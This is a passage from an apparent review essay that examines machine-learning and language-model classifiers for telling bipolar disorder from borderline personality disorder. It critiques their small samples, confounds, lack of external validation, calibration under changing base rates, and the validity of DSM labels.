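One way to get an explanation that people can check is to keep the model away from the diagnosis itself. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, had models translate the ICD-11 criteria into a logic program, which an expert then corrected. In simplified form, a rule for bipolar II might read:

bipolar II if hypomanic episodes ≥ 1 and depressive episodes ≥ 1 and manic or mixed episodes = 0

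A separate program applies the rules to a patient's recorded symptoms and history. It always gives the same answer for the same record, and a clinician can see which of the rules' conditions the patient met.

The researchers tried this on 30 patient records and four diagnoses: bipolar I, bipolar II, and single-episode and recurrent depression. Before correction, GPT-4o's program was right for 22 patients, Llama's for nine, and Gemini's for eight. GPT-4o's program used only past episodes, while Gemini's used only current symptoms. After experts corrected it, GPT-4o's program was right for all 30 patients.

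The perfect score shows only that the two programs agree, because the correct answers came from a program that the researchers had written by hand from the same criteria. The translation step did not always help. GPT-4o diagnosed nine of the first ten patients correctly when given their records directly, but its uncorrected program diagnosed only seven correctly.

The records were also lists of symptoms with durations, not patients' own words. Someone still had to decide whether "three or four wonderful days" was a hypomanic episode, which is often the hardest step in separating bipolar II from borderline. The test left out borderline. Rules for it would be easy to write, since the DSM requires five of nine criteria, but someone would still have to judge whether a person's sense of self is unstable. Kim and Wang also abbreviate bipolar disorder as BPD, which many papers use for borderline,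 so a model that learns from both kinds of text has to infer the meaning from context.

### Rating symptoms instead of naming disorders

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested the step that Kim and Wang left out. A trained actor improvised three interviews, portraying mania, depression and schizophrenia. Ten models read the transcripts and rated 100 symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess. The researchers compared the models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, who watched the videos. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

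The best configuration of GPT-5.1 judged 72% of the symptoms correctly, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. In the mania interview the figures were 76% and 68%, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers used the same three interviews to pick the best of many configurations, so they treat its scores as upper bounds. *Study provides initial evidence of AI's potential in psychopathological assessment*, a statement from ZI Mannheim, the institute behind the study, cautions that the results do not suggest such tools can replace medical judgement.

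GPT-5.1 rated symptoms more cautiously than the clinicians did. The clinicians tended to rate symptoms even when the interview gave no basis for judging them, while GPT-5.1 often answered "not assessable" for symptoms the experts had rated absent. This contrasts with the confident diagnoses in the Polish study, perhaps because this task covered one symptom at a time and explicitly allowed the model to decline. Some of the caution came from missing information, since nine symptoms depended on watching the patient. These included rapid shifts of emotion, which matter for recognising borderline personality disorder. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" in 63% of its ratings of these nine symptoms.

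Video could supply some of what a transcript lacks. Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale built a system around the model Qwen3-Omni that analyses patients' words, tone of voice and behaviour in recordings. Majchrzak reports in *AI potrafi ocenić stan psychiczny pacjenta na poziomie psychiatry* that they tested it on actors portraying conditions including schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. The system rated ten aspects of mental state, such as mood, speech and suicidal thoughts. It made mistakes about appearance and subtle movements, but its overall assessments were close to those of teams of psychiatrists. Actors who prepare a known condition probably show it more clearly than many patients do, and a single recording cannot show how long a mood usually lasts.

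### The case for models that gather information

Many current proposals limit the model to collecting the patient's history before the appointment. Correll (2026), in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, suggests that patients could talk to an avatar at home, which would standardise the history and leave the clinician more time for the main problem. The Korea Times (2026) describes an assistant from the Korean university KAIST and Gangnam Severance Hospital that interviews patients in advance and summarises their symptoms for the doctor. Johns Hopkins is developing a similar tool, PhippsBot. Jacob Taylor, a psychiatrist there, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) that the tool gives no advice and makes no decisions.

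The argument for having language models judge a patient's account is strong when the patient may have bipolar disorder. Clinicians miss past hypomania partly because they do not ask about it, and a program can ask every patient the same questions at little cost. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Lasota, Sikström and colleagues, 2025) lists high costs, heavy workloads and uneven expertise among the drawbacks of interviews by clinicians. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people recorded a spoken diary of about a minute every day for two weeks, and six models scored the diaries. Such diaries could show how long moods last and what sets them off, without relying on months-old memories.

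The quality of a model's ratings depends on the questions the patient is asked as well as on the model. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* found that a model's ratings of people at risk of schizophrenia were about as reliable as human ones. They were typically better when based on semi-structured interviews than on open conversation, because the interviews had drawn out the relevant symptoms. Text that a patient writes without such questions may leave those symptoms out.

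Even with suitable interviews, models can identify illness where there is none. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, the best of 11 open models had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of 58%, so it flagged 42% of the transcripts from people whom researchers had not judged to be at high risk. Most of the errors came from treating ordinary experiences as symptoms. For bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder, the equivalent mistake would be to record a good week as hypomania or a painful break-up as fear of abandonment.

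A clinician can correct such an entry more easily if the summary keeps the patient's words and the dates, and can ask a relative about anything the patient left out. It is uncertain whether clinicians would do so. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulator for studying how psychologists work with a diagnostic program. It notes that research has rarely examined how such a program's design affects whether psychologists accept, adjust or reject its suggestions.

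## From a study's accuracy to one patient's result

A clinician who runs a classifier on a new patient needs to know how likely the result is to be right for that person. A study's accuracy is only a starting point, because it may partly reflect a lucky choice of method or the peculiarities of one hospital. Even when the figure is sound, the chance that a patient's result is right depends on how common each disorder is in the clinic.

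### What the five studies add up to

Dargél and colleagues searched four databases up to March 2025 and found five studies, with accuracies from 61.7% to 89%. The 61.7% comes from the Sydney comparison of people with both disorders and people with borderline personality disorder alone. The lowest accuracy for distinguishing bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder is 73.1%.

Two of the five studies used brain data. *Structural Features Related to Affective Instability Correctly Classify Patients* (Grecucci, Lapomarda and colleagues, 2022) used MRI scans. *A machine learning approach for differentiating bipolar disorder type II* (Nazari, Shalbafan and colleagues, 2024) used cognitive tests and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

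| Study | Input | Bipolar | Borderline | Both | Healthy | Accuracy, bipolar against borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2018 | Daily mood ratings | 48 | 31 | 0 | 51 | 80% |
| Sydney, 2021 | Questionnaires | 82 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 73.1% and 73.9% |
| Sydney, 2022 | Questionnaires | 82 | 52 | 53 | 0 | Not reported |
| Grecucci and colleagues | MRI | 30 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 80% |
| Nazari and colleagues | EEG, cognitive tests | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 89% |

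The review's total of 591 participants is the sum of all five rows. It appears to count 134 people twice, because the 2022 Sydney study reanalysed the 134 people from 2021 and added 53 more. Counting them once leaves 457 people, of whom only 128 had borderline personality disorder alone.

None of the five groups tested its classifier on people from a different source than its training data, so Dargél and colleagues are right that no study reported external validation. They also write that no study reported internal validation, which means testing on people from the same source as the training data, but several studies did this in some form. The Sydney researchers used cross-validation, Grecucci's group left out one person at a time, and the Oxford researchers held back some of their data.

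The review leaves out the Oxford speech studies and the 2022 reanalysis of the Oxford questionnaires. They would have added few new patients because they drew on the same cohort.

### Scans from two cities

Grecucci and colleagues used brain scans from two public collections. Their classifier used the amount of grey matter in each part of the brain, and correctly identified 15 of the 20 borderline patients and 25 of the 30 bipolar patients. It was therefore right for 40 of the 50 patients, while always answering "bipolar" would have been right for 30.

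All the borderline patients' scans came from a dataset collected in Edinburgh. Those of the bipolar patients and healthy volunteers came from one collected in Los Angeles, with a different scanner model and different settings. Images differ from scanner to scanner, so the classifier could have separated the groups partly by detecting which scanner was used. Testing the classifier on one left-out person at a time can't reveal this, because that person was scanned on the same machine as the rest of their group.

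The researchers also shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and found that the real diagnoses gave a clearly better result. This rules out luck but not the scanner, because shuffling the diagnoses also breaks their link with the scanner. Two points count against the scanner as the explanation. The researchers processed all the images in the same way, which may have removed some of the difference between scanners, and a classifier that identified the scanner perfectly would have scored 100%. The study cannot separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the scanner, and its list of limitations does not mention the scanners.

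Other brain-scan results are weaker. Dargél and colleagues cite an MRI classifier that distinguished bipolar patients from healthy people with only 59% accuracy. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a classifier that used connections between brain regions to distinguish bipolar disorder from depression. Its accuracy averaged 66% across the two groups.

### Nine patients and 22 methods

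The 89% is the highest accuracy in the review and probably the least reliable. Nazari and colleagues recorded ten minutes of EEG from each of 45 patients in Tehran. They calculated 318 features from the recordings and cognitive tests, kept 11, and tried many methods. The published results cover 22 methods and a "dummy" that gives everyone the same diagnosis, though Dargél and colleagues count 24.

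Every accuracy in those results is a multiple of one ninth (33%, 44%, 56% and so on up to 89%), so the researchers appear to have tested the methods on nine people. The best method, which gives a new patient the diagnosis of the most similar patients in the training data, was right about eight of them. The dummy classifier was right about seven. The 95% confidence interval for the best method's true accuracy runs from 52% to nearly 100%.

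Nazari and colleagues emphasise a balanced accuracy of 93%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the dummy classifier scores 50%. The published figures fit a test group of seven patients with one disorder and two with the other. The best method was right about both patients in the smaller group and six of the seven in the larger. If its one mistake had been in the smaller group instead, the balanced accuracy would have been 75%.

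Picking the best-scoring method out of many inflates the score further. Suppose 22 methods each classify about 65% of new patients correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 12% chance of getting at least eight of nine patients right, so there is about a 94% chance (1 − 0.88^22) that at least one will appear to be 89% accurate or better. Methods trained on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers this chance, but the best score will still usually be too high.

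The 22 methods in the Tehran study classified an average of 5.7 of the nine patients correctly (63%), which is worse than the dummy classifier. A fair test of the best-performing method would need new patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

Nazari and colleagues attribute their advantage over the Sydney studies to EEG, but an earlier study they cite found no significant EEG differences between bipolar II and borderline patients. In Nazari and colleagues' sample, 21 of the 25 borderline patients were women, compared with seven of the 20 bipolar patients. Labelling every woman borderline and every man bipolar would have correctly classified 34 of the 45 patients, or 76%. If EEG differs between men and women, the classifier may have been partly detecting sex.

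### Moving a classifier to another hospital

External validation means testing a finished classifier on people from another place or time. The researchers keep the features, weights and threshold fixed, because retraining on the new patients would produce a different classifier.

No one has published such a test for bipolar disorder against borderline, but Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of a diagnostic model*, did one for bipolar disorder against depression without mania. They trained classifiers on the records of inpatients in the Chinese city of Hefei and tested them on other Hefei patients, then on 349 inpatients at a hospital in Zhejiang province. The classifiers used sex, age of onset, length of illness and four blood measurements. These are the results for the random forest, which had the highest AUC in Hefei:

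| | Hefei, held-out patients | Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.863 | 0.710 |
| Sensitivity for bipolar disorder | 66.7% | 42.2% |
| Specificity | 87.9% | 84.6% |

The classifier found two-thirds of the bipolar patients in Hefei but fewer than half in Zhejiang. Zheng and colleagues point to differences between the patients. Those in Zhejiang were ten years younger on average and had been ill for less time, and 46% of them had bipolar disorder, compared with 30% in Hefei.

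Blood levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme found in muscle, were higher in bipolar patients in Hefei but did not distinguish the two groups in Zhejiang. The classifier still gave the enzyme more weight there than anything except length of illness. Creatine kinase can rise during mania, probably because people are more active, so perhaps fewer of the Zhejiang patients were manic. The researchers could not check this because they had no measure of mood at the time of the blood test.

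The six methods that Zheng's group compared also ranked differently in Hefei and Zhejiang. The method with the fourth-highest AUC in Hefei had the highest in Zhejiang, and the one with the second-highest in Hefei had the lowest. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so a method's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

Bartoli, Cavaleri and Crocamo (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Bipolar Disorder*, cite a meta-analysis that found a pooled sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 82% for classifiers doing the same task. They caution that reported performance does not rise with sample size, as theory predicts it should, and call on researchers to publish poor results too. If studies with low scores tend to stay unpublished, a pooled average will be too high.

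### How often psychiatric models hold up

Models often perform worse in a new sample. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 308 models that predicted a diagnosis, the course of an illness or the response to treatment. Researchers had externally validated 62 of them. The AUCs in the original and new samples could be compared for 49 of these, and 38 did worse in the new sample. Of the 11 that did as well or better, only four were validated in a sample with more than 100 people who had the outcome.

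The reviewers judged 94.5% of the models to be at high risk of bias. This rating means that flaws in the design or analysis could have inflated the results, though the reviewers did not show that they did. The most common flaw was too few patients for the number of features. A traditional rule is to have at least ten people with the outcome for each feature the researchers consider, and newer advice is to have 20. The median was about four. The Tehran study had 20 bipolar patients for 318 features, or 0.06 per feature, and the 2021 Sydney study had 52 borderline patients for a 113-item questionnaire, or less than 0.5 per feature.

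Other reviews also found a high risk of bias, though they covered different kinds of model. *Implementing Precision Psychiatry* rated 94.3% of its studies at high risk and found that researchers had externally validated only 4.6% of models. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review of 153 machine-learning applications in mental health, only one of which was at low risk. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* found 28 studies with external validation, but most were still at high risk of bias, and many had entry criteria too strict for ordinary practice.

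A 2024 paper in the journal *Science* shows how far scores can fall. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used five drug trials with 1,513 schizophrenia patients and predicted who would be in remission after four weeks. The balanced accuracy depended on who was in the test:

| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The patients used for training | 0.72 |
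| Cross-validation within the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Cross-validation removed most, but not all, of the overestimate of accuracy. In 20 tests of a model from one trial on patients from another, the model predicted outcomes better than chance only three times. Chekroud's group suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may have lacked the right data, or that outcomes depend heavily on local circumstances.

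Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer the simpler explanation that the models had too many features. Chekroud's group used up to 217. Hieronymus's group used 33, mostly ratings of individual symptoms, and predicted better than chance after training on only 384 patients. Adding 104 columns of random numbers lowered a random forest's balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53. Predictions were about as good in 16 of 18 trials as on randomly chosen patients, which suggests that differences between trials were not the main problem.

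This is convincing evidence that such models can generalize to new trials, but their best balanced accuracy there was only 0.68, which is less encouraging about their usefulness. The result also counts against the Tehran and Sydney approach of starting with many possible features and few patients.

Some models remain about as accurate when tested on patients from elsewhere. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* (2023) used data from 6,452 patients at three Dutch organisations, and the AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 whether the researchers tested a model at its own site or at the others. The three organisations offered the same kind of care in one country, which probably helped. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), models of remission in psychosis had a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69%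 in their own samples and 64% to 66% in each other's. A modest score confirmed at other sites is more useful to a clinician than a high score that no one has tested elsewhere.

### When a score of 0.70 means 21%

A clinician may also want to read the classifier's score as a probability. This is safe only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often people have the condition. Of 100 patients who score 0.70 for borderline personality disorder, about 70 should have it. The AUC does not measure calibration, since halving every score would turn 0.70 into 0.35 but leave the AUC unchanged. Meehan and colleagues found that researchers had tested calibration for only 22% of models.

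A classifier's calibration can fail in a new clinic even if it still ranks patients well. Suppose half the patients in the original clinic have borderline personality disorder and the other half have bipolar disorder, and a score of 0.70 correctly gives the probability of borderline personality disorder. The odds of borderline are then 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33 to 1. In the new clinic, only one patient in ten has borderline, so the odds before considering a patient's features are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. For a patient with the same features, the odds are 2.33 / 9, or 0.26 to 1, which is a probability of 21%. The classifier will still give a score of 0.70 unless someone adjusts it.

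Researchers can cause the same problem during training. Zheng's and Nazari's groups both used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending data from real ones until the two groups are the same size. This stops a classifier from favouring the larger group, but it also calibrates the scores to a population in which half the patients have each diagnosis. Where only 30% have bipolar disorder, as in Hefei, a score of 0.50 from an otherwise well-calibrated classifier would mean about a 30% probability of bipolar disorder.

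### The same answer in three clinics

Even when a classifier gives only a diagnosis, without a score, the chance that the diagnosis is correct varies between settings. This chance, called the positive predictive value or precision, depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested.

The 2021 classifier by Bayes and colleagues had a sensitivity of 57.7% for borderline personality disorder and a specificity of 84.1%. Suppose a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 100 with borderline personality disorder and the other 900 with bipolar disorder. The classifier correctly flags 58 of the 100 as borderline, but it also wrongly flags 143 of the 900 (15.9%). Only 58 of the 201 people flagged have borderline personality disorder, so the positive predictive value is 29%.

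| Share with borderline | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance of borderline if flagged | Chance of borderline if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 288 | 79 | 78% | 33% |
| 39% (the Sydney study) | 224 | 97 | 70% | 24% |
| 10% | 58 | 143 | 29% | 5% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but when borderline personality disorder is rare, there are many more bipolar patients it can flag by mistake.

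A likelihood ratio gives the same results with less arithmetic. It compares how often the classifier flags people with the condition and people without it:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.577 / 0.159 ≈ 3.6

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1/9 × 3.6, or 0.40 to 1, which is a probability of 0.40 / 1.40, or 29%. For a patient the classifier does not flag, the ratio is (1 − 0.577) / 0.841, or about 0.5, so a negative result roughly halves the odds.

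These figures are uncertain because the Sydney sample was small. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 2.1 to 6.3, so the 29% could be anywhere from 19% to 41%. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new clinic, but in Zheng's study sensitivity fell by more than a third.

That study also shows how a change in base rate can hide a decline in a classifier's performance. Of the patients the random forest flagged, 74% had bipolar disorder in Hefei and 70% in Zhejiang. The drop was small largely because bipolar disorder was more common in Zhejiang. At Hefei's base rate of 30%, the sensitivity and specificity measured in Zhejiang would give a positive predictive value of 54%.

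### Screening the general population

Base rates matter most when a program tests people who have not sought help, such as the users of a phone app. Suppose 1% of them have an undiagnosed disorder, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Among 10,000 users:

- 100 have the disorder, and the test flags 80 of them
- 9,900 do not, and the test flags 1,980 of them

Of the 2,060 people this "80% accurate" test flags, 80 (about 4%) have the disorder. This share, the positive predictive value, would be 10% if the prevalence were 2.7%, the estimate for borderline personality disorder in the United States.

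Raising specificity increases the positive predictive value much more than raising sensitivity does. If the test found all 100 people with the disorder but still wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the value would rise only to 4.8%. If it still found 80 of the 100 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, the value would be 45%.

A negative result from the original test seems more informative, although someone picked at random from the 10,000 was already very unlikely to have the disorder. Of the 7,940 people who test negative, 20 have it, or about one in 400, compared with one in 100 before the test.

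### What a threshold trades off

Two of Zheng's classifiers show the trade between missed cases and false alarms in practice. In Zhejiang, their AUCs were almost the same (0.710 for the random forest and 0.694 for logistic regression), but logistic regression flagged patients much more readily. Of 161 bipolar and 188 depressed patients, these are the numbers that each would get wrong, along with two rules that need no classifier:

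| Rule | Bipolar patients missed | Depressed patients wrongly flagged | Total cost if a miss counts once | Twice | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93 | 29 | 122 | 215 | 494 |
| Logistic regression | 53 | 73 | 126 | 179 | 338 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 188 | 188 | 188 | 188 |
| Flag no one | 161 | 0 | 161 | 322 | 805 |

The last three columns show the total errors, counting each missed bipolar patient as one, two or five times as bad as a false alarm. The random forest is slightly better if both errors are equally bad, and logistic regression if a miss is twice as bad. If a miss is five times as bad, the hospital would do better to ignore both classifiers and treat every patient as a possible bipolar case.

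How heavily to weigh false alarms against missed cases depends on what happens to the people flagged. A low threshold makes sense if they get a longer interview about past hypomania, because a false alarm then takes only an hour. A false alarm is much more serious if it leads to years of medication. Decision-curve analysis compares the benefit of correct flags with the harm of false alarms across a range of weightings. Zheng's group included one, but Meehan and colleagues found one for only two of the 308 models they reviewed.

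### When a weak test still helps

A likelihood ratio of 3.6 is too low to settle most diagnoses, but it can be useful when a clinician is undecided. Suppose that after an interview she thinks there is a 40% chance that a patient has borderline personality disorder and a 60% chance of bipolar disorder. If the classifier flags borderline, the probability of borderline rises to 71%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 25%. Either result might affect whether she next calls a relative about past hypomania or asks more about the patient's relationships.

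If a clinician is already 95% sure that a patient has bipolar disorder rather than borderline personality disorder, a classifier result of borderline would raise the probability of borderline only from 5% to 16%. She would have little reason to change the diagnosis, though she might check it again.

This arithmetic works only if the classifier adds information the clinician doesn't already have. Many of the Sydney questions restate the borderline criteria. If the clinician has already assessed the patient against those criteria, multiplying her odds by 3.6 counts the same evidence twice.

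Two weak tests can together make a fairly strong one if their errors are unrelated. At a base rate of 10%, one positive result with a likelihood ratio of 3.6 raises the probability to 29%, and a second with the same ratio raises it to 59%. If the second test only repeats the first in another form, as two questionnaires about the same symptoms might, the probability stays close to 29%. A month of mood ratings or a relative's account is therefore likely to add more to a questionnaire than a second questionnaire would.

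## The difference between predicting a diagnosis and establishing one

All five studies in the 2026 review by Dargél and colleagues used DSM diagnoses as the correct answers, so none could have shown that machine-learning classifiers diagnose bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder better than clinicians who follow the manual. Yet Dargél and colleagues write in their abstract that "ML models outperformed DSM-based categorical approaches overall", which suggests that the classifiers do diagnose better.

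In their review, Dargél and colleagues cite the 2021 Sydney classifier as an example, saying it identified bipolar disorder better than the DSM criteria, with 87.8% accuracy. That figure comes from the version that used mostly yes-or-no answers, which classified as bipolar 72 of the 82 people who had received that diagnosis in DSM interviews. The DSM criteria score 82 out of 82 on this measure because it treats the DSM diagnoses as correct. The other ten people count as the classifier's mistakes, even if the interviewers had misdiagnosed some of them.

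To show that a classifier outperforms the DSM, researchers would need a third diagnosis to compare both against. They might follow the 134 Sydney participants for ten years and ask a panel to diagnose each person from the complete history. If the panel agreed with the classifier's prediction for 120 people and with the original interview for 110, the classifier would have done better. None of the five studies made such a comparison. The review's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract, describing the evidence as preliminary and the performance as moderate.

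### From the label to the claim

The argument against reading a high score as proof of a correct diagnosis has four steps:

1. The label is a judgement. An interviewer listened to a person and decided that the criteria for a disorder applied.
2. The classifier estimates that judgement. Even a well-calibrated score is only the chance that an interviewer would give the person that label.
3. A high accuracy shows that the judgement is predictable from the classifier's inputs.
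4. The judgement could be predictable and still be wrong, and the category could be one that people apply consistently although it matches no distinct condition.

Suppose a committee invents a disorder and gives the diagnosis to anyone with at least three of five habits, such as biting their nails, avoiding phone calls and sleeping late. Interviewers could learn to apply this rule and agree almost perfectly. A classifier trained on a questionnaire about the five habits would then predict the interviewers' diagnoses almost perfectly, but that wouldn't show that the disorder is real.

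Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, describe this problem in medicine generally. If the inputs include the measurements that define the label, a model learns only to reconstruct the definition. It performs perfectly on test data built in the same way but fails on real patients who lack some of those measurements. The Sydney questionnaires come close to this problem because they include items about emptiness and identity.

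Classifiers provide better evidence about diagnostic labels when they use inputs that the interviewer never saw. If interviewers had assigned the Oxford labels at random, no classifier could have predicted them for new people from mood questionnaires better than chance. So the labels are associated with some real difference between the groups, but that difference could be current depression, sex or medication.

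van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, calls classifiers of this kind "expert mimicry" systems and argues that their diagnoses can never be more valid than the clinician's. A faster test for cancer can help patients a great deal. Psychiatric assessment is already fairly cheap, van Oosterzee argues, and a quicker route to the same diagnosis leaves the patient with the same description of symptoms. This undervalues speed where psychiatrists are scarce, since someone who would otherwise wait a year might benefit from a good imitation of an assessment.

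### What else a clinician has to do

To establish a diagnosis, a clinician has to rule out other explanations, whereas a classifier with two possible answers always gives one of them, even if the patient has neither disorder. The clinician also follows the course of the illness, because a first manic episode may come years after the first appointment.

A clinician should be able to justify a diagnosis with reasons that others can challenge. "You slept three hours a night for eleven days in March and felt full of energy" is a reason for suspecting mania. The patient can reply that she had a newborn and was exhausted, and her sister can confirm it. A score calculated from 57 signature terms is harder for them to challenge, even if a program lists the terms that contributed most.

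Clinicians can revise a diagnosis when they learn new facts, as the psychiatrist did for the woman who left home to start a marijuana business. The labels in the Oxford mood study were fixed because Perez Arribas and colleagues used the diagnosis each person had at the start and did no further clinical assessments. If someone in the borderline group had a first hypomanic episode in the eighth month, their label would have stayed the same, and a classifier that detected the episode would have scored lower for it.

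Many clinicians also skip some of this work. A clinician who goes through a checklist in a single appointment and never revisits the diagnosis has done little more than a classifier does, since the procedure matters more than whether a person or a program carries it out.

### What makes a diagnosis valid

Even a careful clinician can only apply the categories that psychiatry has. Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five kinds of evidence for deciding whether a category is sound. They applied them to schizophrenia and concluded that cases with a good prognosis were a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. The five studies in Dargél and colleagues' review cover only part of the list:

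| Kind of evidence | What the five studies provide |
|---|---|
| Clinical description | Mood ratings and questionnaires |
| Laboratory study | Brain scans and EEG from small groups |
| Exclusion of other disorders | Mostly by leaving out people with both diagnoses |
| Follow-up | None |
| Family study | None, beyond asking participants about relatives |

Kenneth Kendler expanded the list in 1980. According to *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, the predictive evidence he added includes whether the diagnosis stays the same over time and how patients respond to treatment.

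Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, object that Robins and Guze, who treated running in families as strong evidence that a disorder was valid, assumed that disorders are separate. Severity could also run in families along a continuum with no boundary. Kendell and Jablensky would call a category defined by symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours, meaning that few people have symptoms in between. A few intermediate cases would not matter, just as rare intersex conditions do not abolish the distinction between the sexes. Kendell and Jablensky found little evidence of such zones for most psychiatric disorders, largely because researchers had seldom looked properly.

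Martino, Szmulewicz and Birmaher (2025), in *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, note that critics have attacked this test and that few researchers use it. Judging mainly by course, family history and response to treatment, they find good evidence that mania is a real entity, but little evidence that hypomania is a separate kind of episode. In some studies, people whose hypomania lasted two or three days were as impaired, and had as strong a family history of bipolar disorder, as people who met the four-day minimum. The doubt about hypomania matters for the Sydney study because 78 of its 82 bipolar participants had type II, which can be diagnosed only in someone who has had a hypomanic episode.

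The word "valid" also causes confusion. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* warns that psychiatrists start to treat "validated", meaning supported by evidence, as if it meant "valid", meaning true or real. Machine-learning researchers use "validated" in another sense, for a classifier that worked on new data. A classifier could work on new data from ten hospitals and still predict a category that is not valid.

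### When a category becomes a thing

Steven Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, argues in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010) that psychiatrists came to treat the DSM's working categories as natural objects, a mistake known as reification. Grant reviewers and journal editors expected researchers to use the categories, so few researchers tested whether the categories were right, a situation Hyman calls an "unintended epistemic prison".

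The DSM also affected the search for drugs. Problems with memory and thinking disable many people with schizophrenia, but its criteria did not mention them, and the US drug regulator would not by itself accept them as a target for new treatments. It took a series of special meetings to change this.

When a classifier trained on DSM labels reproduces them, people can take its accuracy as evidence for the categories. In 2018, for example, Perez Arribas and colleagues found a very clear difference between healthy volunteers and people with borderline personality disorder, and wrote that it "supports the concept of BPD as a distinct disorder". They also thought it made it harder to see borderline as an extreme form of normal personality.

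The way these studies recruited people makes a classifier's accuracy weaker evidence that a diagnosis is a distinct category. They recruited patients who already had a diagnosis and volunteers who had none, and excluded people who were acutely unwell or had other significant conditions. Blood pressure readings would separate patients with severe hypertension from healthy volunteers almost perfectly, although blood pressure varies continuously and doctors choose where "high" begins.

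Suppose that mood instability runs from 0 to 10 and that people are spread evenly along the scale. Researchers recruit volunteers who score below 3 and patients who score above 7. Their classifier estimates each person's score, with an error of anything up to 2 points in either direction, and divides the two groups at 5. It classifies everyone in the study correctly. In the whole population, it would still correctly place about 90% of people above or below 5, even though no gap in the scale separates them into two groups.

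A difference between people with borderline personality disorder and healthy people is also not evidence that borderline differs from bipolar disorder. Dargél and colleagues repeat the conclusion, writing that borderline showed "clear separation from both" groups, but Perez Arribas and colleagues report some overlap between the two disorders. The right test, which Perez Arribas and colleagues ask for, is to repeat the study in people "recruited independent of diagnosis".

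### Whether a classifier can surpass its teachers

Random label errors can average out in training, so Van Oosterzee's "never" is too strong. In an experiment described in *Who Said What* (2017), researchers trained a neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing 80% of the labels with wrong ones. When tested against the true digits, the network had an error rate of only 8.23%, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on correct labels.

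If 80% of the labels on images of digits are wrong, but the errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, an image of a 7 is still labelled "7" more often (20% of the time) than any other digit (about 9% each). According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a model trained on the work of several fallible experts can outperform those experts if their errors are uncorrelated. By analogy, a classifier trained on many psychiatrists' diagnoses could average out their individual errors and detect a pattern in daily moods that none of them had noticed.

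However, clinicians' errors often follow patterns, and a classifier learns those too. The digit researchers also had the true labels, so they could confirm that their network was more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Nobody has true labels for these disorders. The Oxford classifier may have been right about some patients whom the psychiatrist had misdiagnosed, but those correct answers would be counted as errors. Its accuracy therefore cannot support the claim that it found a distinct disorder underlying the labels.

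### Whether usefulness is enough

Psychiatrists can defend a diagnosis as useful without claiming that it is valid. Kendell and Jablensky say that a category has utility if it provides real information about prognosis, the likely results of treatment, or causes that researchers can test. They treat validity as all or nothing, while utility varies with the setting. For example, they say that borderline personality disorder is useful to many psychotherapists but not to most biologically minded psychiatrists.

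A diagnosis that leads to the right drug helps the patient whether or not it has a natural boundary, and lithium is the best example. Hyman recalls that in the 1970s schizophrenia seemed about twice as common in the United States as in Britain, because psychiatrists in the two countries diagnosed it differently. The difference mattered once lithium was available, because the drug worked for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia.

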